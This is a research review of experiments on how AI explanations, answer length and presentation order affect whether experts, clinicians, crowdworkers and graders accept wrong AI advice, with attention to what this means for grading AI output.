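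However, people who ignore the AI can also be labeled "deferential". A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the advice has a 78% chance of getting two given cases wrong, compared with 9% for a layperson who is right 69.7% of the time. Physicians may therefore look less deferential than students partly because they knew more of the answers. The comparison also combines all four forms of advice, so it doesn't test whether written rationales swayed students more than physicians.

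### When the AI's answer comes first

The physicians' apparent resilience comes from the half of the experiment in which they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. In the other half, participants saw the advice with the photograph, gave a diagnosis, then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Graders, too, usually see the AI's answer before forming their own view.

Among physicians who received written rationales, the share of deferential participants was 19.0 percentage points higher when the advice came first. This was the largest order effect among physicians for any form of advice, but the evidence for it is weak. After adjustment, the difference was 12.1 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 28.6 (p = 0.150). The 153 physicians were split into eight groups averaging about 19 people, so a 19-point gap amounts to three or four people. Order made almost no difference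 among physicians who received a bare prediction, but this effect did not differ significantly from the one for rationales (p = 0.306). Lay people were more deferential by 7.4 to 9.9 points when the advice came first, depending on its form, but none of those differences was significant.

In the preprint's abstract, Xu and colleagues wrote that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. In the published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they wrote only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The weaker wording fits the data better, because by the end of the second round the order made no detectable difference to overall accuracy in either group.

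Experts can accept many wrong answers even when no rationale accompanies them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard diagnostic categories, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms, so some of each group's drop in accuracy could be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to categorize.

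### More and less persuasive rationales

The quality of an answer's rationale can also vary, which Song and colleagues studied in chest imaging (*Radiology*, August 2026). According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers with different levels of expertise evaluated 100 cases and received a diagnosis and a rationale from a language model. In one set-up, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and diagnosed 76% of cases correctly. In the other, GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and diagnosed 27% correctly.

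Better rationales increased acceptance of wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 1.71, while greater expertise reduced it, with an odds ratio of 0.54. To see what these ratios could mean in practice, suppose that less expert readers accept 30% of wrong suggestions when the rationale is weak, which is odds of 0.43. Multiplying the odds by the relevant ratios gives:

| Reader | Weaker rationale | Better rationale | Rise in percentage points |
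|---|---|---|---|
| Less expert | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| More expert | 19% | 28% | 10 |

In this example, the more expert reader who sees a better rationale accepts almost as many errors as the less expert reader who sees a weaker one.

The calculation assumes that a better rationale multiplies the odds by the same amount for both kinds of reader, but that is the question to be answered. AuntMinnie reports a test showing that the model's confidence had a weaker effect on experts, but it reports no such test for the quality of the rationale. So the published ratios suggest that experts accept fewer wrong suggestions, but they don't show whether good rationales sway experts less.

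The size of the effect also depends on units that AuntMinnie doesn't give. The study scored rationales out of five. If 1.71 is the ratio for a single point, a score of four rather than two would raise acceptance from 30% to 56% for less expert readers, and from 19% to 40% for more expert ones.

Better rationales also made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79, or about 1.27 for acceptance). If this ratio uses the same units as the one for wrong suggestions, better rationales raised acceptance of wrong suggestions more than acceptance of correct ones, and so made readers worse at telling them apart. That would be more worrying than the results of most crowd experiments, where rationales mainly lowered the threshold for accepting any suggestion.

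But Song and colleagues did not assign good and bad rationales at random, and they had no answer-only condition. A model can probably write a more convincing rationale for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis fits the image well, and such a diagnosis would tempt readers even without the rationale. In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking type of chest tumour for a synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. Its rationale scored four out of five and described features that were visible on the scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. The features may have persuaded them as much as the text did. With only ten readers, the estimated effect of expertise also depends on a few people.

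Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate the quality of the explanations in their experiment. When the AI was wrong and the explanations were good, lay people lost 12.0 more points of accuracy with written rationales than with heatmaps (p = 0.033). With poor explanations, the difference was 4.6 points and not significant. But lay people also gained more from correct advice accompanied by a poor written rationale than by a poor heatmap, so they did not simply respond to quality.

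Among physicians who received wrong advice, Xu and colleagues found no significant differences between forms of explanation, whether the explanations were good or poor. They take this as further evidence of resilience. But for good explanations, the interval for written rationales compared with similar images runs from 20 points worse to 20 points better, so there could still be a difference of almost any plausible size.

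An AI's explanation can also be wrong when its answer is right, which matters to graders who are asked to judge the reasoning as well as the result. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison et al., 2024) tested this with 136 people who identified bird species. Both incorrect explanations and the participants' expertise affected how much they relied on the AI. An experiment can't separate the effects of wrong answers from those of wrong explanations if the two always occur together.

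### Screening proposals

*The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports the most direct comparison of the explanation effect in experts and non-experts. In a real MIT Solve competition for projects with a social purpose, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 global health proposals should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a rationale. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so the difference between the last two is an explanation effect, though it covers all recommendations, not just wrong ones.

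Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, which call for personal judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective grounds, which concern facts that a screener can check.

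Lane and colleagues report that these effects were consistent across experts and non-experts. This is the clearest evidence that people more experienced at a task can be swayed by a rationale about as much as others. However, with groups of 72 and 156 people, a test could miss a moderate difference.

The researchers counted screeners as experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, reviewers or financial sponsors. A sponsor may know the competition well but know little about the medical problem a proposal addresses. If relative expertise protects people, this way of dividing the screeners could have hidden its effect.

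The experiment also does not measure overreliance directly. Whether a proposal deserves to go through is partly a matter of opinion, so GPT-4's recommendation can't be checked against an independently correct answer. If the recommendation was sensible, screeners who followed it more often may have made better decisions. Their decisions could be compared with those of an expert panel, but that would show only whether they agreed with the panel.

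For grading, the type of criterion may matter more than the grader's expertise. The rationale added little when screeners could check a recommendation against the proposal, but it had more influence, even on experts, when they had to use their judgment. Comparing a numerical answer with a reference solution is closer to the first situation. Ranking two reports by overall quality, as graders do in GDPval, is closer to the second, and professional knowledge may offer less protection there.

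The researchers also tracked how screeners used the mouse. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale to examine. These screeners may have read more closely and noticed weak reasons. But as Lane and colleagues acknowledge, screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find grounds for overruling it. They suggest that skill in working with AI is a separate form of expertise from subject knowledge. Professional annotators might acquire that skill through practice, even in subjects they have not trained in, but this experiment did not train anyone or follow screeners over time.

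## Experiments that vary the explanation shown to professionals

In the largest experiment that varied written explanations and recruited only professionals, radiologists who read long step-by-step reasoning followed about as many wrong AI diagnoses as those who read a short answer. Radiologists who read an equally long list of possible diagnoses followed more than twice as many. This suggests that format matters more than length, but the AI made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and the researchers did not vary length alone.

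### Three formats of advice for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. The cases came from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and included a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. They typed their diagnoses in their own words, with no time limit and no bonus for accuracy.

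A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of these formats:

- standard output (24 radiologists), which gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation
- chain-of-thought (23 radiologists), which reasoned step by step towards one diagnosis
- differential diagnosis (30 radiologists), which listed five possible diagnoses, the most likely first, each with a short justification.

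The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. They counted a radiologist as following the advice if the typed diagnosis matched the AI's. In the differential diagnosis group, it had to match the first diagnosis on the AI's list. The table shows how often radiologists followed the advice, first when the AI's explanation was correct and then when it was incorrect. No chain-of-thought text gave a correct explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

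| Format | Average length in words | Cases the AI got wrong | Wrong diagnoses followed | Right diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 63 | 5 of 20 | 25.0% / 30.6% | 90.1% / 81.2% |
| Chain-of-thought | 189 | 4 of 20 | none / 30.4% | 90.8% / 94.0% |
| Differential diagnosis | 209 | 7 of 20 | 63.3% / 80.0% | 87.7% / 75.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with the standard output and with the chain-of-thought text, which was three times as long. They followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often with the list, which was only about 20 words longer than the chain-of-thought text.

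Radiologists shown the list followed fewer of the AI's right diagnoses and more of its wrong ones than the other groups did, so the list did not simply make them more willing to accept the AI's suggestions. The published percentages imply that discrimination (d′), the ability to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, was between 1.4 and 2.0 for the standard output, between 1.8 and 2.1 for chain-of-thought, and no more than 0.8 for the list. In most of the crowd experiments, by contrast, a rationale lowered the acceptance threshold and left discrimination roughly unchanged.

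In the paper's main result, chain-of-thought raised the share of correct diagnoses by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The standard output raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5 points, but chance could explain either increase. Chain-of-thought also significantly outperformed the standard output, by 7.2 points, and the list, by 9.7 points.

Those differences in accuracy don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the format also changed how often GPT-4 was right. It was right in 80% of cases with chain-of-thought, 75% with the standard output and 65% with the list, counting only the first diagnosis listed. Radiologists who always copied GPT-4's diagnosis without reading the explanation would have scored 5 percentage points higher with chain-of-thought than with the standard output, and 15 points higher than with the list. After Spitzer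 and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the radiologists' odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought as with the standard output, and 2.8 times as high as with the list.

### How reasoning might expose an error

Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could check it. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, the reasoning covered features of the image, signs in the patient's history and reasons for ruling out other diagnoses. Suppose the AI mistakes a brain tumour for an abscess, and its reasoning mentions a fever and a thin, smooth rim around the lesion. A radiologist can look for the rim and reread the history, and if either claim is false, there is less reason to accept the diagnosis. A layperson could check the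 history for a fever but probably couldn't judge the rim on the scan.

A list of possible diagnoses gives the radiologist less to check. It might rank abscess above tumour and describe the typical signs of each. These descriptions can be accurate even when the ranking is wrong for the patient, so the radiologist finds no false statement that would prompt a second look.

The researchers also point to studies of fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. When people see several named possibilities, they tend to overlook missing ones. A radiologist who reads five diagnoses may therefore stop looking for a sixth. This can explain why someone would choose a wrong diagnosis from a list that lacks the right one, but not why they would choose the first entry when the right diagnosis is also listed. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis second in three of the seven cases where its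 first choice was wrong. In those three cases, the order of the list seems a more likely cause of error than its length.

Palod and colleagues showed crowdworkers arguments for and against an answer, which seemed to reduce overreliance. A list of alternatives may look similar, but it can briefly support each of five diagnoses without giving any reason to doubt the first.

Some results don't fit the idea that radiologists checked the reasoning. Checking should have made them less willing to follow a right diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was wrong. But with chain-of-thought, they followed 94.0% of right diagnoses when the explanation was incorrect and 90.8% when it was correct. With the other two formats, which gave them less reasoning to check, they followed right diagnoses less often when the explanation was incorrect. These comparisons involve different cases, so case difficulty may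 explain some of the differences.

Radiologists also rejected just as many wrong diagnoses when they had almost no reasoning to examine, so there is no sign that chain-of-thought helped them catch errors they would have missed with a short answer. The study does suggest that 189 words of incorrect reasoning did not make these radiologists much more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. LMU Klinikum concludes more broadly that both short answers and unelaborated lists can create misplaced confidence. The figures support this for lists but not for short answers, since radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses least often in that format.

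Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Spitzer and colleagues note that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The chain-of-thought group scored below 80% overall, so its members must have found the right diagnosis in well under half of the cases that the AI got wrong, even though they rejected the AI's diagnosis about 70% of the time. Unlike a clinician, a grader who marks answers as right or wrong only needs to reject the wrong ones, so the figures for following wrong advice are more relevant to grading than the accuracy figures.

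### Few mistakes, on different cases

The comparison between formats depends on very few wrong AI answers. The 30.4% for chain-of-thought comes from 23 radiologists and four cases, or 92 judgments. Even if those judgments were independent, the difference between chain-of-thought and the standard output would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the study could easily have missed a 10-point increase in overreliance. Having only four cases adds more uncertainty, because replacing a case in which no radiologist followed the AI with one in which 80% did would raise the chain-of-thought figure by 20 points.

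Differences between the cases may also explain part of the list's poor result. GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases with the list and on four with chain-of-thought, so on at least three cases it was wrong only with the list. A wrong diagnosis ranked narrowly above the right one may be an especially plausible mistake, and radiologists might have made it without any help. Chance in individual judgments is still too small to explain the whole gap of at least 33 points between the two formats.

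Spitzer and colleagues tried to address this by analyzing only cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with chain-of-thought and 95.8% with the list. Chain-of-thought no longer had a significant advantage.

This check shows that the formats perform similarly when the AI is right, but not whether they lead to the same overreliance when it is wrong. The published percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and the AI was probably right on nearly all of them, because the list group could hardly have reached 95.8% otherwise.

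The control group could provide a better test. If radiologists without AI often typed the same wrong diagnosis that appeared first on the list, then fewer of the errors can be attributed to the list. Subtracting the control group's rate for each wrong diagnosis from the rate with each format would show how much that format added to the errors. The data are public, so others could do this calculation.

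The study also examined relative expertise by matching cases to radiologists' subspecialties. Specialists judging cases in their own field gained 13.0 points of accuracy from chain-of-thought (p = 0.003), 7.9 from the standard output (p = 0.057) and 3.7 from the list (p = 0.351). The order is the same as for radiologists overall. But these figures combine cases with right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether specialists accepted fewer errors.

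### Separating length from format

One of the paper's robustness checks adjusts for the length of the AI's output, the time radiologists took and the length of their own answers. Chain-of-thought was still 4.6 points better than no AI, while the list was 4.8 points worse. This doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the adjustment can't reliably separate length from format. Every radiologist in a group read the same 20 texts, and nearly all the variation in length was between the standard output and the two longer formats.

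The comparison between the standard output and chain-of-thought has the same problem, because the chain-of-thought text added reasons as well as length. The extra length might make an answer more convincing, while the reasons make its errors easier to find. These effects could have cancelled out, leaving the radiologists with similar rates of overreliance. If so, longer text that only repeats a conclusion or adds general background would cause more overreliance than the chain-of-thought text did.

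A better-controlled experiment would show experts the same wrong answers with no explanation, a brief explanation, or a longer version of it. Some of the longer versions would add checkable statements, and others would only be wordier. Steyvers and colleagues came closest to this design, but they tested crowdworkers, and their longer explanations also differed in content.

### Text and heatmaps in the same experiment

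Clinicians with less specialized training do seem to be swayed by text explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. Participants saw the suggestion before answering and only had to judge whether it was right, so the task was much closer to grading than those in most medical experiments.

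Participants judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap, or with both. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition. Its written explanations imitated the way radiologists justify findings in their reports. Participants could earn double pay by finishing in the best-performing fifth, which gave them some incentive to check carefully.

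When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with a text explanation alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. The difference between text and no explanation was clearest when the AI's diagnosis was wrong but the explanation contained a relatively large amount of correct information. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when they saw text than when they saw only its suggestion.

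This result helps address a problem in Song and colleagues' study, where readers might have found a wrong diagnosis convincing even without its good rationale. Kayser and colleagues compared X-rays of the same kind with and without the text. They found that accurate details can make a wrong conclusion more appealing, even to people with medical training. For example, an explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

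When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were also 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because they were more willing to agree with the AI. Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy. These results suggest that text made participants more willing to agree with the AI, much as rationales did in the crowd experiments. The evidence is moderate, since the paper makes many comparisons and several of its results only just reach significance.

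Adding a heatmap to the text explanation reduced overreliance, even though it gave participants more to look at. They took 43.1 seconds with text and a heatmap, 42.8 seconds with text alone and 36.0 seconds with no explanation. The heatmap may have shown some of them that the AI was relying on the wrong part of the image. By contrast, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a second source of AI evidence made people more likely to accept wrong advice. A second source may help only if it sometimes gives people a reason to doubt the first.

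Participants did not notice which explanations served them best. They ranked text highest of the four conditions on average, and they thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all the formats about equally helpful. Asking professionals which explanations they find useful is therefore unlikely to reveal which ones mislead them.

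The difference between these clinicians and Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists is consistent with relative expertise protecting people from persuasive text. But neither study included both groups, and the experiments also differed in the AI model, the kind of text and the task. Typing a diagnosis may require more independent thought than agreeing with one.

### Arrows, boxes and heatmaps

Earlier medical experiments mostly used visual explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine reviewed chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. For half of the X-rays, arrows marked the area that supported the diagnosis. Accuracy was higher with the arrows, by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the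 radiologists (p = 0.120).

The difference between the two increases is about 2 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.5, so these results don't establish that explanations influence only the less expert doctors. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were right almost 95% of the time when they saw arrows on advice labelled as coming from an AI. More importantly, the advice was always correct. A doctor could be accurate just by agreeing, so the experiment can't distinguish doctors who used the arrows to check the diagnosis from doctors who found it more convincing because it had arrows. Gaube and colleagues say further research should test explanations of incorrect advice.

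A 2022 experiment gave 220 US physicians diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists, and most were still in training. They looked at each of eight chest X-rays, then received a suggested diagnosis that they could accept, change or reject. Some saw a "local" explanation, a box around the important part of the X-ray. Others saw a "global" explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease with a note that the AI had found the two X-rays similar.

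When the AI's advice was right, physicians gave the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. No physicians were shown the AI's answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't measure the effect of adding one. It does show that physicians can be wrong about three-quarters of the time after wrong advice, even when they have already looked at the image themselves.

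Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment included the missing comparison and tested whether clinicians would notice visibly bad reasoning. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed patients with respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were among the causes. According to The Hospitalist, they assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions.

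The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, and those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap could see that the model was diagnosing a lung infection from features outside the lungs.

Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The changes from that level were:

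| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps did little to protect clinicians but are unlikely to have done much harm, and most of the damage came from the prediction itself. Jabbour told the university that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. For example, bone density is a clue to a patient's age, and a clinician who did not make that connection might have seen only an odd patch of colour on the heatmap.

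Other experiments also found that simple explanations add little to the effect of an AI's answer. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with heatmaps added. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses. AI suggestions changed their prescriptions, but showing which patient features had most affected the AI's suggestions did not increase the AI's influence. How useful the doctors found those explanations was unrelated to how much the explanations affected them.

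The small effect of heatmaps doesn't show that long text also has little effect. A heatmap marks where the AI found its evidence but gives no argument for a conclusion. Text can include claims that a sign is present, reasons it matters and arguments against the alternatives, all in a confident tone, so experts have more to be persuaded by and more to check. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the same people responded differently to text and heatmaps when the AI was wrong, so results for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Heatmaps also have no equivalent of length, since highlighting more of an image doesn't add reasons.

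In Jabbour and colleagues' visual experiment, clinicians saw evidence of faulty reasoning and mostly failed to use it. This finding probably applies to text too. An expert who knows enough to recognize a false statement in a long rationale could still miss it by skimming, or fail to see that the conclusion depends on it.

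## Studies of people who grade AI output

People who grade AI output, including experts, tend to prefer longer answers. Experts penalize factual errors more heavily than crowdworkers do, so a long answer full of mistakes impresses them less. However, most grading studies compare whole answers, and a longer answer may contain more useful information as well as more argument. The best evidence on reasoning itself comes from crowdworkers who checked facts and accepted more wrong verdicts when an AI assistant explained its verdict.

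### Long answers with errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, an early study, compared crowdworkers and experts as graders. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Six of the answers were about 100 words long and six were about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors and two contained language mistakes. The factual errors could be minor, such as an invented name or a wrong number, or major, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day.

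Graders saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. A pool of 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged all 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200, spending about two minutes on each comparison. "Expert" meant someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The researchers had also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, so the experts probably knew little more about the topics than the crowdworkers did. If the experts graded better, general education or greater care could explain it.

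Wu and Aji ranked the versions with Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a score. If version A has rating R_A and version B has rating R_B, then A's expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is:

Expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The table shows how often a long answer with factual errors would beat a short answer with none, according to this formula and the published ratings.

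| Errors in the long answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor | 65% | 65% |
| Several minor | 59% | 49% |
| Several major | 58% | 31% |

The crowd preferred the long answer regardless of how serious its errors were. The experts rejected it when the errors were serious, but they penalized a single minor error no more than the crowd did. This is worrying for anyone who grades good models, whose remaining errors may be few and hard to spot.

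Wu and Aji report that all their judges favoured longer answers, experts the least and GPT-4 the most. But in the Elo ratings, long versions lead short versions with the same kind of error by an average of 93 points among crowdworkers and 154 among experts. The crowdworkers' ratings were close together for all versions, so the smaller lead may reflect inconsistent judgments more than resistance to length. The experts' ratings are also noisy, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. The study therefore gives little reason to think length sways experts less than it sways crowdworkers, though it does give good reason to think experts care more about errors.

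In a second round, graders rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Among correct answers, experts rated the long version 229 points higher than the short one for helpfulness, compared with 62 points for the crowd. This may be reasonable, since more detail can be more helpful. But experts also rated the long version 140 points higher for accuracy, compared with 93 points for the crowd, even though neither version contained a planted error. Length may have made correct answers seem more accurate, even to experts.

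### Annotators who do the work for pay

The annotators in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) were closer to professional annotators than to experts. They were native speakers of the languages they judged and worked for Karya, an Indian data company that trained them for the task. The researchers collected about 90,000 judgments in ten Indian languages, on questions about health, money and local culture. Three annotators judged each item, and an item took about five minutes. Most of those who gave feedback afterwards had never worked with AI answers before.

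These annotators slightly preferred longer answers. GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the gap was 40 to 100 words, and the annotators favoured length slightly more. The preference weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that very long answers contained gibberish, because models of the time often wrote poorly in these languages. The researchers did not adjust for quality, so some of the preference may reflect better models writing fuller answers.

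Annotators also seem to check less when they compare two answers than when they judge one. They told the researchers that comparison was easier because they did not have to evaluate every aspect of an answer in detail. To rate a single answer for invented information, they had to search online. When annotators had marked both answers in a pair as containing invented information, they still picked a winner 53% of the time. GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. Picking the less bad answer is legitimate, but a developer who sees only the winner would not learn that it contained invented information.

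The annotators agreed with one another reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.54 for comparisons (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when researchers swapped the order of the answers. Neither figure shows that the annotators were right, because people who share a taste for longer answers will also agree with one another.

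### Clinicians who compare answers

Clinicians also tend to prefer longer answers, though it is hard to tell whether length causes the preference. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared language models' answers to medical questions. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for those they rejected. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

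The researchers then fitted a model to predict clinicians' choices from several style features and the language models that wrote the answers. Length no longer made a significant difference, but bold text and lists did. Accounting for style changed the top two places in the ranking of language models but barely changed the ranking overall. The researchers conclude that length adds little to perceived quality after accounting for other factors.

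That conclusion is a little too strong. The estimated effect of length was near zero, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include a moderate effect. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of formatting. If longer answers persuade partly because they look well organized, adjusting for organization removes some of the effect of length.

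*CLR-voyance* (2026) shows how much the choice of models can distort such figures. Raters compared the researchers' medical model with three others on decisions about hospital patients. For spine patients, the longer answer won 98.7% of the verdicts that were not ties, and the researchers suspect this is because their model covered the clinical content more fully. For obesity patients, the longer answer won 98.4% of the time against HuatuoGPT but only 37.0% of the time against GPT-5. A general preference for long text can't explain both results, so the content of the answers must have mattered too.

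### Grading against a checklist

A checklist gives graders less room to follow their overall impression. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, includes criteria such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 grades from 186 physicians, who judged whether answers met particular criteria. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

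Physicians marked a criterion as met 77.0% of the time. Two graders who did so at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance but still differed often. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on whether an answer asked for the context it needed, and lowest, at 19.2%, on how well an answer expressed uncertainty. So even when physicians judge a narrow question, they don't provide a single expert verdict against which to count errors.

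Checklists can also reward length directly. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies HealthBench criteria to Google's AI summaries of medical information. About 70% of the 41,180 criteria used describe content that an answer should include, and the rest describe content to avoid. A longer answer has more chances to meet the first kind, whether or not the extra text persuades anyone.

The effect can be large enough to change which model ranks first. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, adjusts HealthBench scores with this formula:

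Adjusted score = original score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Hard, a set of more difficult questions, c is 0.0000784, so the adjustment subtracts 7.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters. KMed-31B, which wrote answers of about 4,100 characters, ranked above Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before the adjustment and below both after it, with 25.3 points against their 32.0 and 41.2. In tests like these, an AI model usually applies the physicians' criteria, so the adjustment doesn't measure how length affects physicians. But it shows that a test built on expert knowledge can favour long answers even if length doesn't influence the experts themselves.

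### Over an hour for each comparison

Expert graders for GDPval, the test of AI models on professional tasks, had far more time than those in any of these studies, taking 109 minutes on average when they first assessed a task. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement was 71%, compared with the 50% expected if two graders each picked winners by tossing a coin.

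The researchers took tasks on which an expert had preferred the human professional's work to GPT-5's and showed them to other experts in the same occupation. In 23% of these new ratings, the expert preferred the model's work. Experts can spend well over an hour judging a piece of work and still disagree about which version is better, so a single expert's approval is weak evidence that the work is correct.

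Presentation influenced the graders. Of the 2025 models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Appearance is part of the quality of a slide deck or report, so the graders were not necessarily wrong to consider it.

The graders do not seem to have wanted more text, however. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when OpenAI told the model to check its formatting, avoid needless words and keep its covering message to four sentences. The instructions also asked for checks on the content, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers left the length and style of the models' work unchanged, so GDPval can't isolate the effect of length.

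### Showing raters the reasoning

An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closest to measuring how explanations affect grading. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Some had help from an AI assistant that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each of these parts. They treated the majority view of three raters specially trained in fact-checking as the correct answer.

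The main results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdict was right on about 60% of them. Each group of raters, about 72 people on average, saw a different selection of the assistant's output.

The table shows how often raters' judgments matched the assistant's verdict. For raters who never saw the verdict, it shows how often they reached the same conclusion without it. The 57% is calculated from the published regression coefficient, and the last two columns use the standard formulas for discrimination (d′) and acceptance threshold (c).

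| What raters saw | Matched a right verdict | Matched a wrong verdict | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 39% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and evidence | 79% | 36% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | 57% | 0.89 | −0.63 |

Seeing evidence without a conclusion helped raters tell accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. When they also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they agreed with the assistant far more often, whether or not it was right, and told the sentences apart about as well as they did with no help. Most of the crowd experiments showed the same pattern.

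Some of that shift could come from the verdict alone. One group saw only the verdict, and the published range of coefficients implies that its ratings matched wrong verdicts 43% to 47% of the time. Adding the evidence and reasoning would then have raised that rate by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Jain and colleagues compared each group only with unassisted raters, but the published standard errors suggest that the gap between these two assisted groups is at least twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

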